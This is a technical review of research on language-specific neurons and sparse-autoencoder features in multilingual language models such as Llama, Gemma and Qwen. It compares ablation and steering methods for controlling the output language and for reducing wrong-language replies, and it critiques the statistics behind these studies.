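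Le and Li write that CRANE beat both alternatives in every language and test, but the Chinese comprehension results contradict this. Switching off the Chinese CRANE neurons lowered the Chinese score by 1.6 points, about half as much as switching off random neurons did, and lowered the Vietnamese score by 3.8 points.

The evidence for CRANE's Chinese neurons was stronger on open-ended questions, where GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 10. Switching them off lowered the Chinese score from 2.37 to 1.47, while switching off random neurons lowered it only to 2.16. This time, the Vietnamese neurons affected English more than Vietnamese. Switching them off lowered the English score by 1.10 and the Vietnamese score by only 0.21, though the Vietnamese score had little room to fall from 1.93. Switching off the English neurons lowered the English score from 3.23 to 1.64, but switching off as many random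 neurons alone lowered it to 2.10.

Le and Li then switched off the same neurons in LLaMA-2 7B Chat, the version trained for conversation, without selecting them again. The Vietnamese neurons were more selective in this model. Switching them off reduced Vietnamese comprehension from 40.7% to 28.7%, while English and Chinese lost less than 3 points each. But switching off the English neurons harmed Vietnamese more than English on both kinds of test. Some of the neurons still matter after chat training, but Le and Li report no random ablations for this model, so it is unclear how much of the damage is due to the choice of neurons.

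CRANE's best result is good evidence that the model needs these neurons to understand Vietnamese. It isn't evidence that they control the output language, because the comprehension tests don't require the model to write in Vietnamese, and Le and Li didn't identify the language of the open-ended answers.

### Comparing the full range of activations

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* also selects neurons by their activity, but uses more information than LAPE. For each neuron, the researchers record how often each activation value occurs in each of seven languages. They then measure how similar the distributions for two languages are with the overlap coefficient, which is the area the two distributions share.

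Suppose a neuron's activation is low on 5% of French tokens, medium on 20% and high on 75%, while the English figures are 65%, 25% and 10%. Adding the smaller percentage in each range gives 5 + 20 + 10 = 35%, so the overlap is 0.35. It would be 1 if the distributions were identical and 0 if they had no values in common. The researchers use 400 ranges instead of three.

They then split the seven languages into two groups so that the highest overlap between any language in one group and any in the other is as low as possible. They assign the neuron to the smaller group, but keep it only if this highest overlap is at or below a threshold, which is 0.40 for Llama 3.1 8B. For example, if Chinese and Japanese overlap a lot with each other but little with the other five languages, the neuron is assigned to both.

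The method found only 27 neurons specific to Chinese, but 376 that Chinese shares with other languages, 232 of them with Japanese alone. Replacing the activations of the 27 Chinese-only neurons had almost no effect, while replacing those of the 232 shared with Japanese multiplied perplexity by about 3.5 in Chinese and 2.5 in Japanese. Llama may therefore have no sizeable set of neurons that affects only Chinese, at least when the comparison includes Japanese.

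The next table compares the neurons that LAPE and the new method assign to a single language. It shows how much the average negative log-probability per token in that language rises with zero ablation and with mean replacement. A rise of 1 means that perplexity is 2.7 times as high.

| Language | LAPE, zero | LAPE, mean | Distribution-aware, zero | Distribution-aware, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
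| English | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 1.47 |
| Chinese | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| French | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 1.21 |
| Spanish | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 1.84 |
| Vietnamese | 0.41 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 1.66 |
| Indonesian | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Japanese | 1.72 | 2.17 | 0.83 | 1.60 |
| Average | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 1.20 |

Much of the distribution-aware method's advantage over LAPE depends on how the researchers switch the neurons off. With mean replacement, its neurons did 4.9 times as much damage per neuron as LAPE's, averaged over the languages. They did about twice as much damage in total, with about two-thirds as many neurons. With zero ablation, they did about 2.4 times as much damage per neuron and slightly less in total.

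### Moving random neurons equally far

Mean replacement could favour the new method simply because the method selects neurons whose activations differ a lot between languages. Replacing a French value with an average from other languages therefore changes these neurons more than most. Changing any other neurons by the same amount might do as much damage.

The usual random control can't rule this out. In CRANE and in Verma and colleagues' experiments, the random sets have the same number of neurons as the selected sets, but they aren't matched for how far the ablation changes each neuron's value. The study that introduced the distribution-aware method therefore added a second control. For each selected neuron, it moved a random one from the same layer equally far from its average on the target language, measured in that neuron's own standard deviations. The distances averaged between 1.6 and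 2.2 standard deviations, depending on the language.

Switching off the random neurons raised the average negative log-probability by only 0.013, about 1% of the 1.20 increase from switching off the selected neurons. It also harmed the other languages exactly as much as the target language, whereas switching off the selected neurons harmed the others by only 0.006. SmolLM3 gave similar results, with increases of 0.010 for the random neurons and 1.40 for the selected ones.

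This is strong evidence that the choice of neurons matters. The match isn't perfect, because a neuron's effect on the residual stream also depends on the size of its standard deviation and the length of its fixed vector. If these are smaller for the random neurons, the same number of standard deviations has a weaker effect. But this seems unlikely to explain a hundredfold difference.

### Why zeroing English neurons does so little

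The English row of the table has the largest contrast because most of the English neurons are quiet on English and active on other languages. Setting them to zero changes little, whereas replacing their activations with the mean turns many of them on. The result shows that English depends on these neurons staying quiet.

Researchers usually regard zero ablation as harsher than mean ablation. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that zeroing even an irrelevant component can give later layers inputs they don't normally receive, whereas an average is closer to their usual inputs. But that reasoning assumes the average comes from the same kind of text as the test. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) calls the method counterfactual mean ablation when the average comes from a different kind of text. Mean replacement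 in language experiments is of this type, and it can add a misleading signal as well as remove a useful one.

In the researchers' results, mean replacement did 4 times as much damage as zeroing in French and 11 times as much in Spanish. These figures don't support their claim that the two ablations have similar effects in languages other than English. The Spanish neurons' activations average about −0.01 on other languages, so for the typical neuron the two ablations should be almost the same.

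A possible explanation is that about 2% of the Spanish neurons, roughly 12, have a negative average on Spanish. Like the English ones, these may be active on other languages, so mean replacement would switch them on. If so, a dozen neurons that indicate "not Spanish" could be causing much of the damage attributed to all 616. The researchers could test this by replacing the activations of only those neurons.

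### Switching out of English and into it

The researchers also tested whether the English neurons affect the output language of Llama 3.1 8B. To switch the model from English to French, for example, they set the English neurons to their average values on other languages and the French neurons to their average values on French. They then used FastText to identify the language of the output. The table gives the share of outputs in the desired language, averaged over six other languages with 400 texts in each.

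| English neurons used | From English to another language | From another language to English |
|---|---|---|
| LAPE | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| Positive average on English | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| Negative average on English | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| The 68 highest-ranked with a negative average | 0.76 | 0.43 |

Neurons with a negative average on English were very effective for switching out of English, while those with a positive average were better for switching into it. Both groups have 68 neurons, so group size doesn't explain the difference. This pattern fits the ablation results well. Switching on a neuron that is normally quiet on English and active on other languages should push the model towards another language during an English text.

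Comparing 0.15 with 0.75 is more informative than comparing 0.01 with 0.75, because LAPE also selects different neurons for the desired language. The high scores for switching into English are weaker evidence than they appear. The researchers note that the models often answer in English even when the input is in another language, so the English neurons may not have contributed to the switch.

LAPE's neurons can change the output language in other cases. In a separate test on the same model, they switched Vietnamese to Chinese 91% of the time and French to Chinese 65% of the time, but never English to Chinese. In other models too, they often fail to switch the output away from English. In SmolLM3, they never switched English to any of the six languages. In Qwen3 4B, they switched English to Chinese 90% of the time and to Japanese 99% of the time, but to French only 25% of the time and to each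 of the other three languages 4% of the time or less. Gurgurov and colleagues had more success with LAPE in Llama when they selected more neurons and added to their activations instead of setting them to fixed values.

All these tests activate one language's neurons while suppressing another's. They show that making both changes together can switch the output language, but not that suppressing only the English neurons will make the model stop writing in English.

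### Why the studies seem to disagree

Switching off LAPE neurons in LLaMA-2 raises perplexity but hardly affects scores on CRANE's benchmarks, because perplexity and the benchmarks measure different things. The next table shows how replacing LAPE neurons' activations with averages from other languages affected three measures in Llama 3.1 8B, all taken in the target language.

| Target language | Perplexity, relative to normal | Reading comprehension | Maths problems |
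|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 8.7 | −6.2 points | −23.6 points |
| Chinese | 1.4 | −3.3 points | −8.0 points |
| French | 1.2 | −0.7 points | −0.8 points |
| English | 1.0 | −0.3 points | −0.4 points |

After the ablation, Japanese perplexity is almost nine times as high, but the model loses only 6 points on reading comprehension. The scoring method helps to explain this. The model gives each of four Japanese answers a score, and the highest-scoring answer counts as its choice. If the ablation lowers the scores of all Japanese words by the same amount, the ranking of the answers doesn't change, so a model that would no longer write Japanese at all could still pass this test.

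The maths problems are more sensitive, probably because the model has to write out its reasoning before answering. But the researchers take the last number in the output as the answer, whatever language surrounds it, so the model would lose no points if it switched to English and solved the problem correctly.

Accuracy and perplexity therefore don't prove whether the output language has changed. Of the tests in these two studies, only the steering test measures it directly.

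The number of neurons ablated also differs between studies. Armstrong and colleagues zeroed 2% of all neurons for each language, or about 9,200 in Mistral 7B, whereas LAPE assigns roughly 0.2% to each language in LLaMA-2 7B. They cite CRANE's criticism of LAPE, but they too selected neurons by activity, and they found severe damage, especially in Chinese. Even when they zeroed only 0.5% of neurons, Mistral's perplexity on Chinese was more than 400 times as high as after random ablation. Selecting neurons by activity can therefore find neurons that a model needs to predict a language, even if LAPE misses many of them.

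### Is there a single neuron for the output language?

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* looked for neurons that represent language in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found no single neuron that decides the output language. Such a neuron would have made ablation a simple test. The study asked the model for the opposites of six words, such as "big", in nine languages, and used a form of relevance propagation to estimate how much each neuron contributed to the answer.

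Hundreds of neurons distinguished one language from the others. One neuron in the last layer accounted for about 24% of the output score in Hindi and almost none of it in the other languages. But the experiment used only six one-word answers per language, so it could have missed a neuron that controls the output language mainly in longer texts.

The result is still informative, because the same researchers found that a single neuron can have a large effect on other behaviour. They asked the model 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For most of them, they could make the state more likely than the capital as the answer by changing the strength of one neuron (in this example, Texas rather than Austin). The output language, by contrast, seems to depend on many neurons. Gurgurov and colleagues likewise warn that studying isolated neurons may overlook larger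 networks that handle language.

The combined output of many components can be enough to change the output language. When Qian and Scherrer copied a residual stream from a translation into English, they found that the average stream from many such translations worked as well as one from a single sentence. Adding the difference between the average streams of the successful and unsuccessful translations worked equally well. Across six pairs of translation directions in Gemma-3 4B, 68–94% of outputs ended up in English. One fixed direction in the stream can therefore change the output language. But attention also contributes to the stream, so the result doesn't show that feed-forward neurons produce this signal.

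*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* also describes how to test whether a group of neurons is both sufficient and necessary for a behavior. To test sufficiency, the researchers set all neurons outside the group to their average values, and to test necessity, they do the same to only the neurons in the group. In a grammar task where Llama 3.1 8B had to choose between verb forms such as "is" and "are", about 200 neurons passed both tests almost perfectly. The researchers didn't run these tests on the output language.

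## Does ablating learned features work better than ablating neurons?

No single neuron seems to control the output language, but neurons may be the wrong units to study. A model probably handles far more concepts than a layer has neurons, so one neuron may help represent many unrelated concepts, which researchers call superposition. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, give this as a reason to distrust neuron-based methods. They instead ablate learned features, which are directions in the model's state that each tend to represent one concept.

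### Removing a direction instead of a neuron

Suppose a layer has two neurons. French text adds (0.6, 0.8) to their activations and text about cooking adds (0.8, −0.6), each multiplied by the strength of the concept. A French recipe with a strength of 5 for both concepts gives activations of (7, 1). The table shows how much of each concept is left after each ablation.

| Ablation | Activations | French | Cooking |
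|---|---|---|---|
| None | (7, 1) | 5 | 5 |
| Neuron 1 set to zero | (0, 1) | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Neuron 2 set to zero | (7, 0) | 4.2 | 5.6 |
| French direction removed | (4, −3) | 0 | 5 |

Zeroing the first neuron destroys both concepts, and zeroing the second leaves most of the French concept. Removing the direction (0.6, 0.8) removes only the French concept, but this works only because the two concepts' directions are at right angles. If a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons, some directions must overlap, and removing one then disturbs others.

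In a real model, nobody knows the directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder learns them from the states that the model produces on a large amount of text. It consists of an encoder and a decoder:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here, x is usually the residual stream after one layer, for one token. The encoder turns x into a much longer list of feature activations, f, in which ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then reconstructs x from f as x̂. Training brings x̂ close to x while keeping almost all of f at zero, so each token's x̂ is built from only a few features. A feature's direction is its column in W_dec. For Gemma 2 2B, Google's Gemma Scope autoencoders turn the 2,304 numbers in the stream into 16,384 features per layer.

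Directional ablation removes a feature's direction from the stream:

x′ = x − (d · x)d

The vector d is the direction, scaled to length 1. In the example, d · x is 0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 1 = 5, so the operation subtracts 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4).

Zeroing a neuron removes only what that neuron adds in one layer, while directional ablation removes everything in the residual stream that lies along the direction, including what attention and earlier layers added. Ablating two features is therefore not necessarily a smaller change than ablating a thousand neurons.

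### Two features for each language

Deng and colleagues studied Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B in ten languages. They ran 100 sentences per language through each model and scored how monolingual each feature is:

score = average activation in the language − average activation in the other nine

For example, feature 13788 in layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B has an average activation of 16.51 on Chinese, 4.69 on Japanese, 2.49 on Korean and less than 2 on each of the other seven languages. Its average over the nine non-Chinese languages is 1.10, so it scores 15.4 for Chinese (16.51 − 1.10).

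The score does little to exclude features that two languages share. A feature with an activation of 16 on French and Spanish and zero on other languages would score 14.2 for each of the two, compared with 16 if it responded only to French. In practice, the second-ranked French feature is also one of the top two Spanish features in six layers of Gemma 2 2B.

Deng and colleagues also tested whether the features respond only to individual words by replacing the final noun in sentences with its translation. A French or Korean noun after Spanish text activated the Spanish feature more, and the feature for its own language less, than the same noun did on its own. The effect was stronger for French nouns than for Korean ones. The features therefore respond to the language of the surrounding text as well as that of the word, which fits their role in helping to keep a reply in one language.

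They removed the top two features for a language from one layer at a time and measured the loss, which is the average negative log-probability per token. The loss rose much more on text in the target language than on other text, and the size of the effect varied greatly between layers. The paper plots these results without listing the values. The scale for French features in Gemma 2 2B runs to 8, so the loss probably rose by several units in the most affected layers. A rise of 5 would make perplexity about 150 times as high.

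In some layers, removing both French features together raised the loss on French by more than the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. On Spanish and Japanese, the joint effect was about equal to the sum, and on Japanese it was close to zero in every layer. Deng and colleagues conclude that the features of one language work in synergy.

Some of this synergy could be a product of how loss is calculated. In the earlier invented example, the French word had a score of 6, the English word 4 and the Spanish word 3. Suppose that removing either French feature lowers the French score by 2:

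| Features removed | French score | Probability of French | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0.84 | – |
| One | 4 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Both | 2 | 0.09 | 2.24 |

Removing each feature separately raises the loss by a total of 1.38, but removing both together raises it by 2.24, even though neither feature changes what the other does. When effects are small, their combined effect is closer to their sum, which could explain why Spanish and Japanese showed no synergy. Comparing the scores of French words before the model converts them to probabilities would show whether the features really depend on each other.

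### Finding features from text in one language

Comparing languages requires text in all of them. *LangFIR* (Wong, Sajjad and Siddique, 2026) replaces the other languages with random tokens. It takes about 100 sentences in the target language and generates a random token sequence of similar length for each. By default, it keeps the features active in every sentence, then discards those also active in every random sequence. The discarded features mostly respond to things like punctuation and spacing.

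In Llama 3.1 8B, this removes nearly all the candidates and usually leaves fewer than five features per language. In a test on Portuguese, German, Polish, Chinese and English, the strongest feature for each language except English was almost inactive on the other four. The test didn't include a close pair such as Portuguese and Spanish, and random tokens can't filter out a feature that those two languages share.

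Wong and colleagues then ablated the top two features for each language, again one layer at a time. The loss rose substantially in the target language and hardly at all in the others, and the rise was generally larger in later layers. Like setting neurons to zero, ablating features had almost no effect on English.

Information about English may be entangled with general concepts and spread over many features. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* adds that the English features may be more specialised. In Llama 3.2 1B, for example, one responds to conversational English and another to formal or factual writing, so neither covers the whole language. English may also depend on other languages' features staying inactive, as it seems to with neurons, but removing English features can't test this.

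### Pushing the output into another language

Wong and colleagues also used the features to steer the model towards a target language. They added the features' directions to the residual stream while the model translated English sentences using a prompt that didn't name the output language. The table gives averages over twelve languages and three datasets. The combined score multiplies the share of outputs in the target language by their BLEU score. DiffMean, the averaging method that did best in *CLaS-Bench*, needs no autoencoder.

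| Model | Target language: LangFIR | Target language: DiffMean | Combined: LangFIR | Combined: DiffMean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 62.2% | 53.5% | 15.5 | 15.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.2% | 85.3% | 26.6 | 23.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.7% | 74.2% | 23.4 | 22.2 |

In the two larger models, the features changed the language less often than DiffMean but gave better translations when they succeeded. Naming the language in the prompt worked better than either method, with 82–95% of outputs in the target language and combined scores of 22 to 36.

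The averages combine very different results across languages. In Llama 3.1 8B, the method succeeded 95% of the time for Spanish but only about 13% for Vietnamese and Dutch. Results for a single language also depended on the settings. Chinese reached 90% on one dataset, with features added at layer 18, but 0% on another, where the tuning procedure had chosen a single feature, layer 12 and a weaker push.

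Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering*, changed the output language by adjusting a single feature. They compared feature activations on 1,000 English sentences and their translations, picked the features that differed most, and raised one of them by its average difference between the two languages. Given 500 English prompts, Gemma 2 9B continued in Chinese 97.8% of the time, Japanese 93.8%, Spanish 88.8% and French 85.2%. These rates may be slightly too high, because the researchers tried three features per layer and reported the best.

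The continuations Chou and colleagues print are fluent but don't always make sense. After "Artificial intelligence is important because", the Spanish feature produced "es la inteligencia que tiene el ser humano" ("it is the intelligence that human beings have"). On a multilingual similarity measure, the steered texts scored between 0.40 and 0.51 against their prompts. Chou and colleagues consider this good because two unsteered English continuations of the same prompt score 0.46 against each other, but that isn't a proper baseline because it doesn't compare a continuation with its prompt.

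One feature can succeed even though no single neuron decides the output language, because a feature's direction can combine the contributions of many components. Chou and colleagues traced the language features in layer 29 and found that one attention head contributed far more than any other. The analysis is correlational, but it suggests that ablating feed-forward neurons might leave the output language unchanged because much of the language signal comes from attention, which those ablations don't touch.

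How researchers choose the units also matters. In *WASD*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a version of Gemma 2 2B with parts replaced by more interpretable components. They searched for a small set of units that kept the output the same when the prompt changed. Fixing the activations of these units made the model complete English prompts in Chinese 89.4% of the time, compared with 14.8% when they fixed the five units with the highest estimated contributions to the output.

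Features can also determine when to apply steering. Deng and colleagues added a steering vector only on tokens where features of the language they wanted to steer away from were active. This gated steering beat ordinary steering in 21 of 27 combinations of model and language, but they applied it to three layers and ordinary steering to only one. When Wong and colleagues applied each method to one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, gating lowered the success rate from 74.2% to 67.6%.

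### Features and neurons in the same model

Results from different models can't show whether features work better than neurons. Two studies tested both in the same model, and they point in opposite directions:

| Test | Model | Neurons | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage from suppression, by perplexity | Llama 3.2 1B | Smaller and less confined to the target language | Larger and more confined to it |
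| Steering towards a chosen language, out of 100 | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 80.1 | 42.3 |

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* applied a version of LAPE to about two million features and found 540 that were specific to one of 15 languages. It then subtracted a fifth of each feature's maximum activation at every token, and did the same to LAPE neurons. Changing the features did more damage, and the damage was more confined to one language. This is the best evidence that features are more selective, but it isn't quite a test of ablation, because subtracting a fixed amount can push a feature below zero on tokens where it was inactive. A fifth of the maximum may also be a larger change for a feature than for a neuron, which would explain why the damage was larger but not why it was more confined.

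The selection rule might explain that second difference. The researchers kept only features specific to one language, whereas the original LAPE can assign a neuron to several. A fairer test would use only features and neurons that are each specific to one language.

In Llama 3.2 1B, the features also identified a text's language almost as accurately as fastText, while the neurons did badly. In Gemma 2, features and neurons did about equally well, so the advantage of features may depend on the model.

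The second result comes from *CLaS-Bench*, where the neuron method did better than the feature method in all 32 languages. The gap was 11 points in Chinese but 84 in Vietnamese. The neuron method worked best when it also switched off the neurons of other languages, whereas the feature method only added and switched nothing off.

*CLaS-Bench* suggests that the autoencoders reconstruct the stream imperfectly or were trained on too little text in some languages. The feature method could also be applied at fewer layers, because autoencoders were available for only five layers of this model. It worked best at the highest strength tested, so a higher strength might have helped.

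The selection method is probably the larger problem. *CLaS-Bench* used the average difference between languages over all features, rather than a few language-specific ones. When Wong and colleagues tried this approach in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, only 11.2% of outputs were in the target language, compared with 67.7% for their selected features. The *CLaS-Bench* result is therefore weak evidence against selected features. But Wong and colleagues didn't test LAPE neurons, so their experiment doesn't show that selected features work better than neurons.

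There is even less evidence for comparing text quality, because *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* examined what Llama 3.2 1B wrote when its language features were activated, but not when its language neurons were. Activating the features more strongly made both the target language and incoherent text more frequent. Some outputs mixed languages within a sentence, as in "Precipitación by City".

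### Dependence on the autoencoder

Features depend on the autoencoder that learned them, and another autoencoder trained on the same model may learn different ones. The Gemma Scope autoencoders were trained mainly on English text, so their features for other languages may be poor. Feature labels can also mislead. In Llama 3.2 1B, a feature labelled Japanese also responds strongly to parts of Bulgarian words, and one labelled Turkish responds to verb endings in Romance languages. Verma and colleagues also applied LAPE to features, to study units that are easier to interpret than neurons. The features it selects may respond to the script rather than the language, as many LAPE neurons do.

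Few models have suitable autoencoders. *CLaS-Bench* couldn't test features in Aya Expanse 8B because no public autoencoder existed for it. Wong and colleagues needed an autoencoder for every layer, which limited them to three models with at most 8 billion parameters, all from families trained mostly on English. Repeating many of the neuron experiments with features would therefore require training new autoencoders.

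The larger gap is that Deng et al. and Wong et al. identified the output language only when steering. When they removed features, they measured the loss on existing text, so it is unclear what the models would write without those features. The steering results don't settle this, because adding a Chinese feature can make a model write Chinese even if the model can also do so without that feature.

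## Do the same neurons explain and cure wrong-language replies in ordinary use?

Models also answer in the wrong language when their neurons have not been altered. A question in Korean may get a reply in English, or a Chinese word may appear in a Hebrew sentence. This is called language confusion, and it resembles the output of ablated models closely enough to suggest a common cause. If the neurons for the user's language are too weakly active, strengthening their activity should help, and if another language's neurons are too active, switching those off should help.

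### How common are wrong-language replies?

Marchisio and colleagues built the Language Confusion Benchmark to measure the problem in 15 languages. It has 2,600 prompts that call for a reply in the language of the prompt and 4,500 English prompts that ask for a reply in another language. They left out questions answerable in a word or two. Each reply stops after 100 tokens, so the benchmark misses any switch that comes later.

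The benchmark reports the line-level pass rate and a word-level pass rate, which covers only the replies that passed the line test. It then combines them in a harmonic mean:

combined score = 2 × line rate × word rate / (line rate + word rate)

Suppose 60 of 100 Arabic replies have every line in Arabic, and 54 of those 60 contain no stray English word. The line rate is 60%, the word rate is 90% and the combined score is 72%. Other papers use these names differently. *TLPO* (2026), which proposes a training method to reduce language confusion, defines the word pass rate as the share of all words written in the right characters. A reply with one foreign word in a hundred scores 99% on that measure but fails Marchisio and colleagues' test.

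These are the line-level pass rates for some of the models they tested in 2024, all trained to follow instructions:

| Model | Reply in the prompt's language | Reply in another language, on request |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 48.3% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 46.0% | 30.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.0% | 81.4% |
| Mistral Large | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| Command R+ | 99.2% | 91.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.9% | 92.4% |

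Llama 3 passed on every English prompt, 31% of the German ones and none of the Korean ones. Llama 3.1 passed on all the German and Korean prompts, so Meta had largely fixed this form of the problem without editing neurons.

Rarer errors persisted in 2025 models. Zhang and colleagues counted translations containing at least one character from the wrong script. GPT-5-Chat put Chinese or Japanese characters into 0.57% of its translations and Latin letters into 0.67%. Claude Sonnet 4 made no Chinese or Japanese errors and put Latin letters into 0.35% of its translations. The largest Qwen3 model's error rates were 2.27% for Chinese or Japanese characters and 5.07% for Latin letters.

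### Does the text look like an ablated model's?

All the forms of confusion in the benchmark also appear after ablation. Llama-3-8B's English email to a Japanese manager would count as a full-response error, and BLOOM's "tierra" in a French sentence is a switch partway through. When Llama models use the wrong language, it is usually English, both in the benchmark and after ablation.

Marchisio and colleagues attribute the low Llama scores mainly to a tendency to answer in English. They do not describe the severe damage seen after ablation, such as endless loops and strings of digits. They also do not report words that change script halfway through, although their dictionary rule could miss some of these.

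A bigger difference is that confusion is intermittent. A model that answers one Turkish question in English may answer the next in good Turkish, so it can still write the language. At the points where Qwen3-8B was about to switch to the wrong language, Zhang and colleagues found a token in the right language among the three most likely 99.3% of the time. The wrong-language token ranked first 57% of the time, so always picking the most likely token would have avoided fewer than half of the errors. Ablation can do far more damage. When Armstrong and colleagues zeroed the Chinese neurons in Mistral, the correct Chinese tokens lost almost all their probability.

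Ordinary confusion therefore looks more like the model giving the wrong language a slightly higher probability than like the loss of the right one. Switching off a language's neurons could produce similar replies if it weakened the language only slightly, but that similarity isn't evidence that the same neurons cause ordinary confusion.

### Replacing one token

The closest study of what causes wrong-language replies is *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, by Nie, Schmid and Schütze. They compared an instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B, which often replies in English when it shouldn't, with a version that had further training on multilingual conversations and rarely does this.

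In each confused reply, the researchers located the confusion point, the first token in an unintended language, and replaced it with the token the multilingual version produced for the same prompt. Averaged over the 14 languages other than English, this raised the share of lines in the right language from 36% to 71%. A single token evidently has a lasting effect on the language of the reply, though the original model still went wrong in other ways.

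Nie and colleagues used the tuned lens on Arabic, Portuguese, Turkish and Chinese prompts to see what happens inside the model before a confusion point. English tokens dominated the predictions in the early and middle layers for both correct and confused replies. In the last few layers, target-language tokens overtook English in the correct replies but not in the confused ones. Nie and colleagues conclude that confusion is a failure to move from the shared representation to the target language, as the three-stage account would predict.

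Part of this result is true by definition. The researchers sorted the replies by output language, so the two groups had to differ by the last layer. The lens also shows how late the difference appears.

### Switching off 100 neurons

Nie and colleagues next looked for neurons that push the model towards the wrong token at the confusion point. They scored each one by how much its contribution raises the token's log-probability:

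importance = log p(wrong token, with the neuron) − log p(wrong token, without it)

A neuron that raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.4 scores log 2, or 0.69. Most of the high-scoring neurons were in the final layers. But a neuron could score highly because it helps with the meaning of the answer, and switching it off would then damage the reply. To avoid this, the researchers calculated the same scores in the multilingual version and chose the 100 neurons whose scores fell the most. They set these neurons to zero while the original model wrote its replies.

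The table shows the percentage of lines in the right language. The average covers all 14 languages.

| Language | Original | One token replaced | 100 neurons zeroed | Multilingual version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 24 | 64 | 89 | 94 |
| Russian | 28 | 83 | 89 | 100 |
| Arabic | 33 | 75 | 85 | 99 |
| Turkish | 38 | 56 | 57 | 97 |
| Japanese | 17 | 55 | 50 | 96 |
| Korean | 24 | 49 | 40 | 100 |
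| Average | 36 | 71 | 78 | 98 |

This is a large effect for about 0.02% of the model's feed-forward neurons, but it depends on how the neurons are chosen. Zeroing the 100 that most often ranked among the top 300 left average accuracy at 36%, while zeroing those with the highest total importance raised it to 67%. When the researchers chose neurons using one set of questions and tested them on another, accuracy still rose from 40% to 74%.

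The edit did little apparent harm on other tasks. Accuracy on a multilingual inference test fell from 46.4% to 44.9%, and scores on a sentiment test hardly changed. However, the edited model comes within five points of the multilingual one only in Portuguese, Chinese and Italian, and is 60 points behind in Korean, so Nie and colleagues exaggerate when they write that it matches the multilingual model in most languages.

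The method has a drawback as a practical cure, because choosing the neurons requires a version of the model that no longer has the problem. It is more useful as an explanation, since it shows that a few neurons in late layers contribute to confusion in this model. Nie and colleagues chose neurons that promote a wrong token, not neurons that are more active in one language than in others, and they didn't check whether LAPE or average precision would select the same ones.

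### Subtracting the intruding language

In Qwen models, the unwanted language is often Chinese. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) presents sparse autoencoders for these models and gives an example of Qwen3 drifting into Chinese while answering an English prompt. The researchers ranked the features active in the reply and suppressed a strong one for Chinese. The model then answered entirely in English.

Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) provide broader evidence in *SASFT*, using five Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. They collected replies that contained Chinese characters by mistake and measured how active the Chinese feature was at each token before the switch. On average, its activation rose gradually as the first Chinese token approached. *Qwen-Scope* also reports this analysis.

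A rise like this could be a warning sign, but the average covers only replies that switched languages. If the feature also rises in many replies that stay in the right language, it would be a poor predictor. It could also rise because the model is about to write a Chinese word, whatever the reason.

They then tested whether the feature matters by subtracting it from the last layer's residual stream, at the token just before the switch:

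x′ = x − λd

The vector d is the feature's direction, and λ sets how much of it to remove. A larger λ prevented more of the switches. Subtracting the English feature instead hardly changed the number of switches, so the effect depends on which direction is subtracted.

Unlike the directional ablation described earlier, this method subtracts a fixed amount regardless of how much of the feature is present. A large λ can therefore push the model away from Chinese as well as remove the signal for it. Because the last layer feeds directly into the token scores, subtracting the feature there is close to lowering the scores of Chinese tokens directly. The result shows that changing the feature at the last layer can change the output language, but the original error may arise in an earlier layer.

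Deng and colleagues consider the method impractical for everyday use. The subtraction must be large to have much effect, probably because earlier layers carry the same signal, and large changes can harm other abilities. Their alternative, SASFT, trains the model to keep the feature low. During fine-tuning, it adds a penalty whenever the Chinese feature rises above its usual level on text in another language.

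With ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen3-1.7B put Chinese characters into 0.81% of replies that should have had none, compared with 0.22% with SASFT. Across five models and three unwanted languages, SASFT more than halved the error rate in 23 of 30 comparisons. A simpler penalty on the probability of Chinese tokens cut the rate to 0.53% in Qwen3-1.7B. In Qwen3-8B, the rate was 0.66% with SASFT and 0.70% with the simpler penalty, so using learned features does not always work much better than penalizing a list of unwanted tokens.

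### Why ablation can both cause and cure confusion

Earlier experiments destroyed input-language fidelity by ablating the language of the prompt. Here, ablating the intruding language restores it. The two results fit together if the languages compete for each token. In this invented example, a model is answering a French question, and its best English word has a slightly higher score than its best French one:

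| Intervention | French score | English score | Word chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 5 | English |
| English weakened by 2 | 4 | 3 | French |
| French strengthened by 2 | 6 | 5 | French |
| French weakened by 2 | 2 | 5 | English |

Only the gap between the scores matters, so weakening English and strengthening French by the same amount have the same effect. A successful repair therefore doesn't identify the cause, because weakening English would fix the reply even if the original problem was that French was too weak.

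Zhang and colleagues' own remedy leaves the model's neurons unchanged. They trained a small network that uses the model's final state to predict which scripts are appropriate for the next token and blocks the rest. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, it cut Chinese and Japanese errors from 1.0% of translations to zero and Latin-script errors from 4.4% to 0.4%. This success doesn't show that confusion arises because the model lacks such a filter.

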